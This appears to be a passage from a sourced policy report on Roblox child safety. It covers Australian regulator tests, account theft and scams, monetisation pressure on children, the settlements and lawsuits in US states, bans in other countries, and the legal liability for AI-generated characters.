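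### The Australian tests

In September 2025, Roblox promised eSafety that it would make children's accounts private by default and stop adults from contacting under-16s without a parent's consent. At the end of the year, it told the regulator that it had done so. eSafety then decided to test the changes directly, according to its *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*.

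eSafety published the results in August 2026. Its announcement gives few details of the method, such as how many test accounts it used, what ages they had or exactly when it ran the tests. The timing matters because Kids and Select accounts reached Australia in May, and the tests may have come first. For most of the findings, though, the sample size is unimportant, since a single account is enough to show that a feature exists. The testers found that:

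- Adults could send connection requests, similar to friend requests on social media, to young children without a parent's consent.
- Adults and children could read and answer each other's posts in forums outside games, also without consent.
- Anyone on Roblox could see whom a child was connected with.
- Anyone could see a child's profile, including the account name, avatar and interests, and the child had no way to hide it.

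Ars Technica's *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids* (2026) adds that the requests didn't alert parents, and that an adult could search one child's contacts for others to approach. A contact list can contain up to 1,000 people, according to eSafety's guide for parents.

These gaps would have existed even if the camera check had put every player in the right age band. Roblox had applied its strictest age limits to chat and left other forms of contact open, so an adult stranger could still have sent Nora a request. The request alone wouldn't let him message her, but she would see his name, and he could learn what she likes from her profile.

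Roblox maintained that it was already meeting its legal obligations. It nevertheless signed an undertaking that eSafety can enforce in court, and agreed to:

- prevent adults from contacting children they don't know without parental consent
- make children's accounts private by default
- provide accessible reporting tools that tell users the outcome of their complaints
- pay for an independent audit of its safety measures, including age estimation.

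The first two repeat the promises of September 2025. The audit is new, and eSafety says it is the first required under Australia's Online Safety Act. The audit could supply the missing error figures if the auditor measures them and eSafety publishes the results.

Roblox had three months, until around 20 November, to make the changes. In early October, The Queenslander reported that the company had introduced more measures in response to the undertaking, but the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said, "We'll have to see what they actually deliver in the coming months". Neither eSafety nor an auditor appears to have confirmed since then that Roblox has done everything it agreed to.

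The company's own assurance would not be enough. *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that a Roblox spokesman said in August that the company had delivered on its commitments of the previous 12 months. The regulator's tests, however, had found children's profiles open to everyone. According to Sinha (2026), in *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia*, the undertaking lasts three years, and if Roblox breaches it, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to order the company to comply.

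## Scams, account theft and pressure to spend

Age checks and chat filters protect children from people who want to reach them. But a thief may want only the child's Roblox account, which can hold things that other people will pay for.

### How Robux move

Suppose Nora wants an outfit that costs 299 Robux in *Dress to Impress*, a fashion game. *Request for Investigation of Roblox Corporation* (2026), a complaint by the American advocacy groups Fairplay and NCOSE, lists the smallest bundle as 500 Robux for $4.99. Her father buys the bundle, and she has 201 Robux left after paying for the outfit. Roblox keeps 30% of the outfit's price and credits the game's developer with 70%, about 209 Robux. For clothes in Roblox's own Marketplace, the shares are reversed, and Roblox keeps 70%.

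Developers can exchange Robux for money once they have collected 30,000, which are worth about $114. Because players pay far more for Robux than developers get back, developers receive only 26.6% of in-game spending, according to Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026). Roblox also announced that, from June, developers would receive 37.8% of what age-checked adults in the United States spend in games that use a newer type of avatar. Such a game now earns about 42% more from each Robux an American adult spends than from each one a child spends. In the first quarter of 2026, Roblox paid creators $423 million, about a quarter of what customers spent.

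Some items also have a resale price. Roblox lets sellers limit how many copies of an item exist, and its Marketplace shows up to 180 days of price history. Fairplay and NCOSE give the example of a crown, limited to 3,000 copies, that first sold for 95 Robux. By September 2025, the cheapest copy cost 458 Robux. A Fairplay researcher also bought a costume for 17,000 Robux, more than $200, and other players inspected her avatar to check that the costume was genuine before complimenting her.

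A thief can inspect avatars just as easily. A stolen account may come with rare items, an unspent balance and a completed age check. People were already selling age-checked accounts on eBay in January. The owner has little protection, because Roblox's terms define Robux as a revocable licence and don't require the company to give refunds. Roblox doesn't ask for an email address at sign-up, which probably makes it harder for some children to prove that an account was theirs.

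### The common frauds

Many frauds begin with an offer of free Robux. WeLiveSecurity's *Looking for free Robux?* (2026), from the security company ESET, describes three ways of stealing accounts: fake giveaways, "generators" that promise free currency, and copies of the Roblox login page. A generator can't work, because Roblox stores the balances on its own servers, but a nine-year-old has no reason to know that. If she types her password into the copied page, the thief can log in as her.

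Other thieves hide malicious software in game tools. *New malware disguised as popular Roblox cheat tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a fake version of Xeno Executor, a program for cheating in Roblox, that could give an attacker control of the whole computer, including the webcam. *Millions of kids are searching Google and YouTube for free Roblox shortcuts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that hackers hide spyware inside working tools, so the child suspects nothing. The software can also take her parents' passwords and bank logins if they use the same computer.

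An older player might cheat Nora in a trade without using any software, by persuading her that a common pet is rare, or by promising to give something back and then leaving the game. Yubo Kou and colleagues interviewed 20 Roblox developers in a 2025 study that Fairplay and NCOSE quote, and the developers listed scamming among the risks to children they had seen in their own games. The Russian security company F6 counted six common schemes for stealing from Roblox players, according to CNews' *F6 выявила шесть схем кражи игровых ценностей пользователей Roblox* (2026).

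### How much thieves take

The largest recent case comes from Ukraine, where police arrested three people in April 2026. They had lured players with password-stealing software disguised as in-game bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Arrested for Hacking Over 610,000 Roblox Accounts*. The software also copied session cookies, small files that keep a user logged in. A thief with a copied cookie can open an account without the password.

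It is unclear how many accounts were stolen in this case. The Record's *Ukrainian police detain hackers suspected of stealing thousands of Roblox accounts* puts the number at more than 610,000. But Paganini (2026), in *Large-scale Roblox hacking operation shut down by Ukrainian authorities*, also writes that the group scanned 610,000 profiles to find the valuable ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group marked at least 357 accounts as "elite" and made over $225,000. That is about 37 cents per account if spread over 610,000 accounts, or about $630 if spread over 357. The true average may be somewhere in between, but the thieves probably made most of their money from a small number of valuable accounts.

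Search data also provide some evidence of how many people are exposed to malicious cheats. The research site Cybernews counted Google and Yandex searches for cheats for 17 games in 184 countries, according to TechSpot's *Fake Roblox cheats are delivering password-stealing malware to family computers* (2026). Roblox had more searches than *Call of Duty*, *Valorant* and *Minecraft*. But searches only measure interest in cheating, and most people who search for a cheat may never download an infected one.

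Neither source shows how many victims were children. Search counts don't include ages, so the "millions of kids" in Udinmwen's headline is a guess based on who plays Roblox. In the Ukrainian case, police described the victims only as Ukrainian and foreign players. Police figures are also likely to miss typical thefts from children, since few families would report the loss of a virtual pet. A survey asking children whether they had ever been tricked out of an account or item would be more informative.

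### What generative AI could add

The Ukrainian group used a false offer and password-stealing software, neither of which requires generative AI. Most accounts of how generative AI is likely to contribute to fraud on gaming platforms are still forecasts, some more convincing than others.

Fluent messages in any language would help a gang reach children abroad, but fluency matters less here than in bank fraud, because real children make spelling mistakes too and a scammer's wouldn't stand out. A cloned voice could imitate a friend, but the thief would first need recordings of that friend. Recordings of a famous YouTuber are easy to find, so a fake video in which a well-known player gives away Robux seems a more serious threat, and Roblox's chat filter can't block a video on another platform. Children already copy such players. In *Understanding Children's Avatar Making in Social Online Games*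 (2025), many of the children interviewed took ideas for their avatars from YouTubers.

The forecast of quickly built imitation games is the best supported, because developers can already build games quickly with AI. Mobilegamer.biz names two hits from the third quarter of 2026, *Break and Steal an Egg* and *Huss Valley*, that their makers created almost entirely with AI. There is no sign that either is fraudulent. A dishonest developer could use the same tools to copy a popular game, sell worthless items in it and abandon it. But the developer would be paid in Robux and would have to exchange them through Roblox, which could stop the payment, a check that thieves avoid when they sell stolen accounts for cryptocurrency.

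Some of this may already be happening. A child who loses an account to a scam message and a fake login page can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Pressure to spend

In most of her purchases, Nora pays for an outfit and gets it, so nothing is stolen. The dispute is about how the game persuades her to pay and whether she understands the price.

On 20 May 2026, Fairplay and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), joined by seven other organisations, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Roblox for unfair and deceptive practices. Fairplay campaigns against screen time for children, and NCOSE is a conservative group best known for opposing pornography, according to The Star's *US advocacy groups seek FTC probe into Roblox for kid spending* (2026).

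Part of their complaint is about the currency. The price of a Robux depends on the size of the bundle, the device and whether the buyer uses a gift card. Many games also add their own currencies. In *Blade Ball*, a fighting game, players can exchange Robux for Coins, and Coins for a seasonal currency, such as the Starfish of summer 2025. They lose the seasonal currency when the season ends. The game has had at least 45 of these currencies. Bundles can also leave players with Robux they haven't spent. Nora's 201 leftover Robux won't buy a second outfit, so she has a reason to ask her father for another 500.

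The groups also object to artificial scarcity. In *Grow a Garden*, the seed shop restocks every five minutes and shows some seeds as sold out, although a virtual seed costs nothing to copy.

Their strongest examples involve chance. Loot boxes are containers that a player pays for before seeing what is inside. Roblox allows them if the developer shows the odds before the purchase. One *Blade Ball* prize wheel has six slices of equal size, but a small "Odds" button reveals that one of the prizes comes up only 1% of the time. Even a player who finds the button may not realise what such a number means in practice. If *p* is the chance of winning on each try, the number of tries needed for a 99% chance of winning at least once is

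n = log(0.01) ÷ log(1 − p)

The first row below is the complaint's own worked example, and the others use odds that its authors found in *Blade Ball*.

| Chance per try | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 21 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.8% | 87 | 574 |
| 0.02% | about 3,500 | about 23,000 |

To find the likely cost, Nora would have to multiply one of these numbers by a price in Coins, then convert the Coins to Robux and the Robux to dollars, which few adults would do in the middle of a game.

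The complaint documents these designs with screenshots, so it is good evidence that they exist, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm they do. *Advocacy groups file complaint against Roblox* (Gioino, 2026) reports two alarming cases from the complaint. A ten-year-old spent more than $7,000 in two months although her father had tried to cap her spending, and another girl spent over $5,000 without understanding that the money was real. But campaigners choose the worst cases, and much of the evidence about children's feelings comes from Fairplay's own focus groups.

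### What 1.4% leaves out

Roblox "strongly disputes" the claims, according to The Next Web's *Fairplay and NCSE ask the FTC to investigate Roblox over child safety*. A spokesperson told Gioino that most games are free to play, that nobody has to buy Robux, and that the company bans real and simulated gambling. The spokesperson added that only 1.4% of the 132 million daily users in the first quarter of 2026 were paying users.

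That is about 1.85 million people a day, and it sounds like a tiny minority. However, Roblox's letter for the same quarter reports an average of 31 million paying users a *month*. Both figures can be right, because different people pay on different days:

1.85 million × 30 days ≈ 55 million payments

55 million ÷ 31 million ≈ 1.8 paying days per payer each month

The daily figure counts each person who paid that day once, so the daily share of users who pay would be low even if everyone paid occasionally. If all 132 million users bought Robux on five days a year, about 1.4% of them would pay on an average day.

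The monthly figure is more useful. If Roblox has about 350 million monthly users, as the University of Sydney estimates, roughly 9% of them pay each month. The share who pay at some point in a year must be higher, but Roblox hasn't published it. The letter also doesn't break down payers by age.

Minors probably account for most of the spending on Roblox, even though American adults bring in over 50% more per user than American under-18s, according to the company. If that gap held worldwide, and if adults made up 26% of all users, as they did among users whose ages were checked, about 65% of the money would come from minors. Adults would have to spend nearly three times as much per user as minors to account for half. The average payer spent $19.25 a month in the second quarter, according to WN Hub's *Roblox's revenue for the second quarter increased by 36%*, but an average is of little use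 for understanding cases where a child spends thousands.

### What children say about random rewards

For *'Literally just child gambling'* (2025), University of Sydney researchers interviewed 22 children aged 7 to 14 and their parents, and gave each child a debit card with 20 Australian dollars to spend. Eighteen of the children played Roblox, and 12 bought something there. Four bought things like toys, sweets and bicycle parts.

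Many of the children valued what they had bought but struggled to understand the prices. When the researchers asked a 13-year-old what Robux cost in Australian dollars, the child replied, "I can't even begin to grasp that". Children and parents described random rewards as "scams" and "child gambling", and some purchases led to family arguments.

The study is too small to show how common these experiences are, and children may spend a researcher's money more freely than their own. It also can't show whether loot boxes lead to gambling problems later, which would require following children for years. It does show that some regular players don't understand the prices, a problem that disclosing the odds won't fix.

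The researchers also created a Roblox account with a stated age of 12 and could immediately buy random rewards in *Adopt Me!*, despite Australian rules introduced in 2024. The university calls these rules a ban for under-15s, but the University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) describes them as a requirement for higher age ratings. It also reports that many games in the app stores did not comply a year later.

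In a second study, the team played 15 of Roblox's top-earning games between October 2025 and February 2026. *Misleading and Deceptive Monetisation in Roblox* (2026) documents 14 misleading or unfair practices, and the researchers found misleading purchases in 14 of the 15 games, according to the University of Sydney's *Inside the pay-to-play world of Roblox targeting children* (2026). Some games prompted players to spend after a loss or showed them a "near miss", in which they seemed to have only just missed a prize. Others advertised "daily discounts" that were available every day, according to Information Age's *Roblox sucking up money from young players*. The result covers the games where players spend the most, but it doesn't apply to Roblox's millions of smaller games, because a game can become a top earner partly by using such methods.

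### An AI agent that looks for what sells

Developers can already use Roblox's tools to test which price for an item is "optimal". Suppose 1,000 players see a sword at 100 Robux and 60 buy it, while another 1,000 see it at 150 Robux and 45 buy it. The higher price brings in more, 6,750 Robux compared with 6,000. The test doesn't record the buyers' ages or whether they later regretted the purchase.

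Roblox's planned experiment agent will take over part of the work of thinking up tests. Roblox says the agent is meant to raise "engagement, retention, and monetization", and sets no limits for children in its announcement. The announcement doesn't mention whether the agent may suggest timers or random rewards in games for nine-year-olds, or whether developers may run spending tests on players under 13. Roblox may add such limits before release, and its existing rules on random items would presumably apply to anything the agent suggests.

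Small gains add up quickly when tests are easy to run. If a developer adopts 20 changes in a year and each raises spending by 2%, total spending rises by 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate children, as long as the agent proposes many changes and the developer keeps the ones that earn more.

Younger players spent less per hour after Roblox changed its ranking system to favour retention, so the choice of goal seems to matter. Favouring retention offers some protection because players who feel cheated may leave, but it can also reward designs like *Blade Ball*'s prizes for logging in on consecutive days.

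Roblox has now checked the ages of most of its users, so it could exclude under-13s from any test meant to raise spending, or treat refund requests and parents' complaints as evidence against a change. Either would probably cost it some revenue, and customers' spending in the third quarter was already 12% lower than a year earlier, according to Mobilegamer.biz.

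## Regulators, courts and the speed of correction

A platform has little commercial reason to adopt a safety measure that costs it revenue, so the pressure to adopt one often comes from outside. Children keep using the faulty version until someone notices the failure, a regulator or court acts, and the platform changes its product. In Christiano's formula for low-stakes settings, this delay is *k*, and the formula is reassuring only if a system can do little damage during that delay.

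### How long one correction took

Adults on Roblox could message children they didn't know, and this is the failure with the clearest dates. In the Los Angeles County Counsel's *Complaint for Public Nuisance, Violations of California False Advertising Law*, the county alleges that until November 2024 the default settings let any user send friend requests and private messages to any other, regardless of the ages on their accounts. The table combines the county's account with events from other sources.

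| Date | What happened | What an adult stranger could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First year in Bloomberg Businessweek's count of US arrests linked to grooming on Roblox | Message a child of any age |
| 2024 | Bloomberg publishes its count, Nevada opens an investigation, and Hindenburg attacks the company in October | The same |
| November 2024 | Roblox changes the defaults for accounts registered to under-13s | Message teenagers, or pose as a child with a false birth date |
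| September 2025 | Roblox promises eSafety to stop adults contacting under-16s without a parent's consent | The same |
| January 2026 | Roblox requires age checks for chat worldwide | Chat with under-16s only if the check is wrong or someone gets round it |
| August 2026 | eSafety reports that adults could send young children connection requests | Depends on whether Roblox has kept its latest promises |

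The main correction took about eight years counting from 2018, or about a year and a half counting from Bloomberg's article. Roblox made its first, partial change within two months of Hindenburg's report.

Roblox could probably have made its November 2024 change years earlier, because the change relied only on the birth dates users typed in, which the company had collected all along. Roblox could fairly reply that cheap and accurate age estimation from faces didn't exist in 2018, but this change didn't depend on it.

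A year of delay is expensive at this scale. The county cites an average of 82.9 million daily users in 2024, 40% of them under 13:

82,900,000 × 0.4 × 365 ≈ 12 billion days of play by under-13s

If one such day in ten million led to severe harm (the invented rate used earlier for all users), a year's delay would mean severe harm to about 1,200 children.

Fortnite had a similar problem. In December 2022, the FTC announced that Epic would pay $275 million over alleged violations of children's privacy law and turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. The FTC alleged that Epic's own employees had urged it to change the voice chat default as early as 2017. Epic therefore took about five years to change a setting that exposed children to strangers, but half an hour to stop Darth Vader from swearing. The swearing was public, embarrassing and easy to fix, unlike contact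 between strangers, which also made the games more sociable.

It is hard to prove that outside pressure caused Roblox's changes. Enough Is Enough, an American group that campaigns for internet safety, argues in *EIE Says New Roblox Plans to Protect Children are Positive* (2026) that the company acted "only when faced with lawsuits". Roblox describes its age checks to Ofcom as voluntary. The timing supports the group's claim, though a company that expected lawsuits might also have acted voluntarily.

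Investors, by contrast, can discourage safety measures. In June 2026, shareholders sued Roblox over "bullish" statements about growth after the age checks, according to Law360's *Investors Say Roblox Misled With 'Bullish' Age-Check Claims*. They allege that the share price fell nearly 20% when the truth came out. The complaint is about what Roblox told investors, but executives can also see from it that a safety measure can be costly.

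### What the states and counties allege

Los Angeles County sued Roblox in February 2026. One of its claims is public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large, such as pollution. The county argues that Roblox's design lets adults find and groom children, and that taxpayers pay for the resulting policing, child protection and counselling. It bases the case on "Roblox's own conduct", which matters because US law often protects platforms from claims about what their users write.

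Nebraska's case, filed on 4 March, is mainly about deception. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Roblox falsely claimed to take "every precaution possible" while thousands of its games were highly inappropriate. It also alleges, citing Wired's reporting, that the age checks put adults in children's chat groups. A deception case is generally easier to prove than a claim that Roblox's design caused a particular child's abuse, because the state can compare the company's statements with its practices.

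These are allegations, and some details conflict. Nebraska alleges that Roblox has no minimum age, while Los Angeles County says it is five. Roblox told Ofcom that its sign-up form offers no birth dates for children under five, which supports the county's account, although someone could easily select a false date for a younger child.

Roblox denies Los Angeles County's allegations and says it will defend the case, according to Outlook Respawn. Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit* reports that in September a judge appeared ready to reject the company's request to dismiss the suit. Roblox's lawyer asked him to remove at least some allegations on free speech grounds.

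### What the settlements changed

Nevada settled with Roblox on 15 April 2026 without filing a contested lawsuit. Its investigation began in 2024, according to *Roblox reaches kids safety agreement with Nevada* (2026). News reports valued the deal at $10 million or $12 million, but the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Legal Agreement with Roblox* (2026) lists $10 million for children's programmes, $1 million for a safety campaign and $1.5 million for a police liaison post, a total of $12.5 million.

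Under the agreement, adults and under-16s may chat with each other only if they are trusted friends, and Roblox may not encrypt messages involving minors. Roblox already had both policies, so the agreement mainly makes them harder to abandon if they slow the company's growth.

Other states followed:

- Alabama settled for $12.2 million on 21 April and will spend the money on police officers in schools, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026).
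- Mississippi's $14 million, announced in June, consists of $5 million in penalties and $9 million for education, according to KFBK News Radio's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026).
- South Dakota's settlement in July was the largest of these, as the title of the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Announces $15 Million Settlement With Interactive Gaming Platform Roblox* (2026) indicates.
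- Kansas agreed in September to $9.8 million over three years and a $500,000 awareness campaign, according to KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*.

Including Nevada's, these settlements total $64 million. Roblox had revenue of $1.47 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $16 million a day, so the total is about four days' revenue. If Roblox breaches the Kansas agreement, it owes $10 million, which is less than a day's revenue. The money alone is unlikely to change how the company behaves. The risk of many more cases, bad publicity and court orders probably matters more.

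### Whether families can sue in open court

By August 2026, 177 private suits over child exploitation were pending against Roblox before one federal judge in California, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026). The panel had counted 85 in January. By mid-November there were about 200, according to Haberler's *Roblox mağdurları ABD Senatosu'nda ilk çocuk güvenliği oturumunda dinlendi* (2026), and families have filed scores more in state courts.

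Roblox wants these cases to go to arbitration, in which a private judge decides a dispute out of public view. Its terms of use, which everyone accepts when opening an account, require this. Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026) describes the case of Myra, whose daughter joined at eight. According to the lawsuit, Myra had turned on parental controls, but a man in Australia posed as a child on Roblox and tried to meet her daughter. The FBI intercepted him.

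Roblox calls its arbitration agreement "consumer friendly and cost effective". Arbitration can be quicker than a trial, and a family might prefer privacy. But Roblox wants to impose it on families who have chosen to sue publicly. Meta and Snap have similar clauses and have chosen not to enforce them in comparable cases.

The families also have a strong argument from contract law, because American courts generally let minors cancel their contracts. In October, federal appeals judges considered a related case about gambling with Robux, in which the owner of another website wanted a trial over whether children had agreed to arbitrate. One judge asked if he wanted nine-year-olds to testify about whether they had entered a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*.

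Chatterjee reports that Roblox has used the arbitration clause to block lawsuits. By June, however, several judges had refused to send cases to arbitration, and Roblox was appealing, according to Claims Journal. The clause has still caused delay. A hearing on arbitration in the federal test cases is due on 13 January 2027, according to a law firm's guide, *Roblox MDL FAQ*.

The dispute affects what regulators and other platforms can learn, as well as the families' compensation. A public lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, such as records of when employees first warned about a feature, and these may come out at trial. Arbitration would probably keep most of them private.

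Congress may decide whether families can sue over harm from tech products after accepting an arbitration clause. In November, Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill that would let them, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*. The next day, a Senate subcommittee heard from two survivors, a lawyer from NCOSE and a law professor, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Roblox and Online Gaming* (2026). Haberler reports that Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, declined an invitation to testify.

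### Ofcom's demands and Roblox's legal reply

Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom the power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In 2026 the regulator asked the platforms most popular with children for four things:

1. Stop strangers from contacting children, using "highly effective age assurance" to protect everyone under 18.
2. Make recommendation systems safe for children.
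3. Tell Ofcom that they have assessed the risks of a significant update before releasing it. Ofcom called this "an end to product testing on children" and mentioned new AI tools in particular.
4. Enforce their own minimum ages.

Roblox replied that neither the Act nor Ofcom's children's code places it under "a specific duty or recommendation" to use highly effective age assurance. It argued that the law requires measures in proportion to a service's own risk assessment and allows alternatives to those in the codes. It then described its age checks in detail, but said this didn't mean it accepted any obligation to have them.

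The legal argument is plausible, because the children's code ties its strictest age checks mainly to services that allow content such as pornography, which Roblox bans. But a company can withdraw a voluntary measure, so Roblox could drop its age check much more easily in Britain than in Nevada, where the check is part of a court judgment.

Ofcom and Roblox also disagree about which ages to protect. Ofcom wants the limits on contact with strangers to cover all under-18s, but Roblox separates adults only from under-16s, so adults could still contact 16- and 17-year-olds even if age checks were perfectly accurate.

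Roblox said that it shares Ofcom's aim on AI tools and reviews the safety of projects before launch. It removed the description of this review from the public version as commercially sensitive. It also promised to try to notify Ofcom of major changes, although it says the law doesn't require this. Outsiders still can't tell what tests a tool such as Build must pass before children use it.

### Bans and chat shutdowns

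Some governments have blocked Roblox altogether. Their stated reasons usually concern children, but not always:

| Country | Blocked | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2020 | Children's mental health | Agreement in December 2025, with chat off |
| Turkey | August 2024 | Content that could lead to child abuse | Still blocked in June 2026 |
| Kuwait | August 2025 | Harmful content and parents' complaints | Access restored, with chat off |
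| Algeria | September 2025 | Too few tools to protect children | Access restored in 2026, with chat off |
| Iraq | October 2025 | Contact that exposes children to exploitation and blackmail | No reported return |
| Russia | December 2025 | "Extremist" material and "LGBT propaganda" | Access restored in June 2026 |
| Egypt | February 2026 | Children's use of the internet | No reported return |

Threatening a ban can quickly get a company to promise safeguards, though proof that they work is harder to obtain. On 20 March 2026, a Philippine agency threatened to block Roblox. The government dropped the idea 18 days later, on 7 April, after the company announced new safeguards.

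A ban also punishes every player for what a few do, and a government can use child safety as cover for censorship. Russia's reasons included content that many other countries would consider harmless. The agreements with Jordan, Kuwait and Algeria are more informative. These governments accepted the games once strangers could no longer talk in them, so they evidently saw chat as the main danger.

### Which rules reach the AI itself

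Most of the cases above concern contact between people. Fewer rules apply to what an AI system does with a child's data or says to a child.

COPPA, the main US privacy law for children, generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The FTC updated the law's rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of them. Personal information now includes face templates and voiceprints, and a company needs separate consent before it gives a child's data to another company to train AI. If Nora asks the hospital's receptionist a question aloud, the game may use the recording to answer her without a parent's consent, as long as it deletes the recording immediately and uses it for nothing else. The rules don't cover whether the receptionist's answer is sensible.

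California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots' conversations with users. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, then at least every three hours they must tell the user to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

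The law exempts a video game character if it is "limited to replies related to the video game" and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. A scripted character easily qualifies. One that runs on a language model may not, because a persona prompt can't guarantee that the character will avoid those topics. The receptionist who helps Nora with her homework seems to fall outside the exemption.

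That alone doesn't bring her under the law, because a companion chatbot must also be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Since Epic and Roblox both restrict characters' memory, most characters that children meet on their platforms probably don't qualify. These limits therefore protect the companies legally as well as protecting children. A developer who gets round them could unknowingly turn a shopkeeper into a regulated companion chatbot.

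Australia focuses more on what a chatbot might produce. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, providers of AI companions must keep children away from sexual, violent and self-harm content or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. In the EU, the AI Act requires that players in multiplayer games be told when a character is AI. Neither approach settles who must compensate a child harmed by an AI character.

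### When the platform's own model does the harm

Suppose a player writes on a noticeboard that Nora should keep a secret from her parents. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating the platform as the publisher of that message, because someone else provided it. That protection may not apply if the AI receptionist gives Nora the same advice, because no other player wrote it.

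Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for information that it helped to create, even "in part". The platform is arguably responsible because it chose the model, trained or adjusted it, and decided which replies to block. Nora didn't write the answer to her question. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would not be protected.

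A platform could argue that its model is a neutral tool, and that the developer's instructions and the player's words determine its output. US courts have often asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The defence is fairly strong if a player tricks Darth Vader into repeating a slur, since the player supplied the slur, but weak if a child asks an innocent question and gets dangerous advice.

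Even without Section 230's protection, a company is liable only if the family shows that it was negligent, sold a defective product or broke some other law. Companies argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech and that software is a service, so product law doesn't apply to it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

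Build creates a harder case. If a stranger contacts a child through the unfiltered noticeboard in Nora's forest game, the harmful message comes from a user, but Roblox's model wrote the code that left out the filter. Section 230 would probably protect Roblox from a claim about the message, but a claim about the code has a better chance. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed how fast users were travelling, because the claim concerned the company's design rather than anyone's post.

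Platforms can also try to pass responsibility to developers by contract, as Roblox does when developers use another company's model. The contract may decide who pays in the end, but it doesn't stop an injured child from suing Roblox. It also makes little sense for Build, where the developer may be a ten-year-old who can't read the code. Roblox is by far the best placed to find the missing filter before anyone plays.
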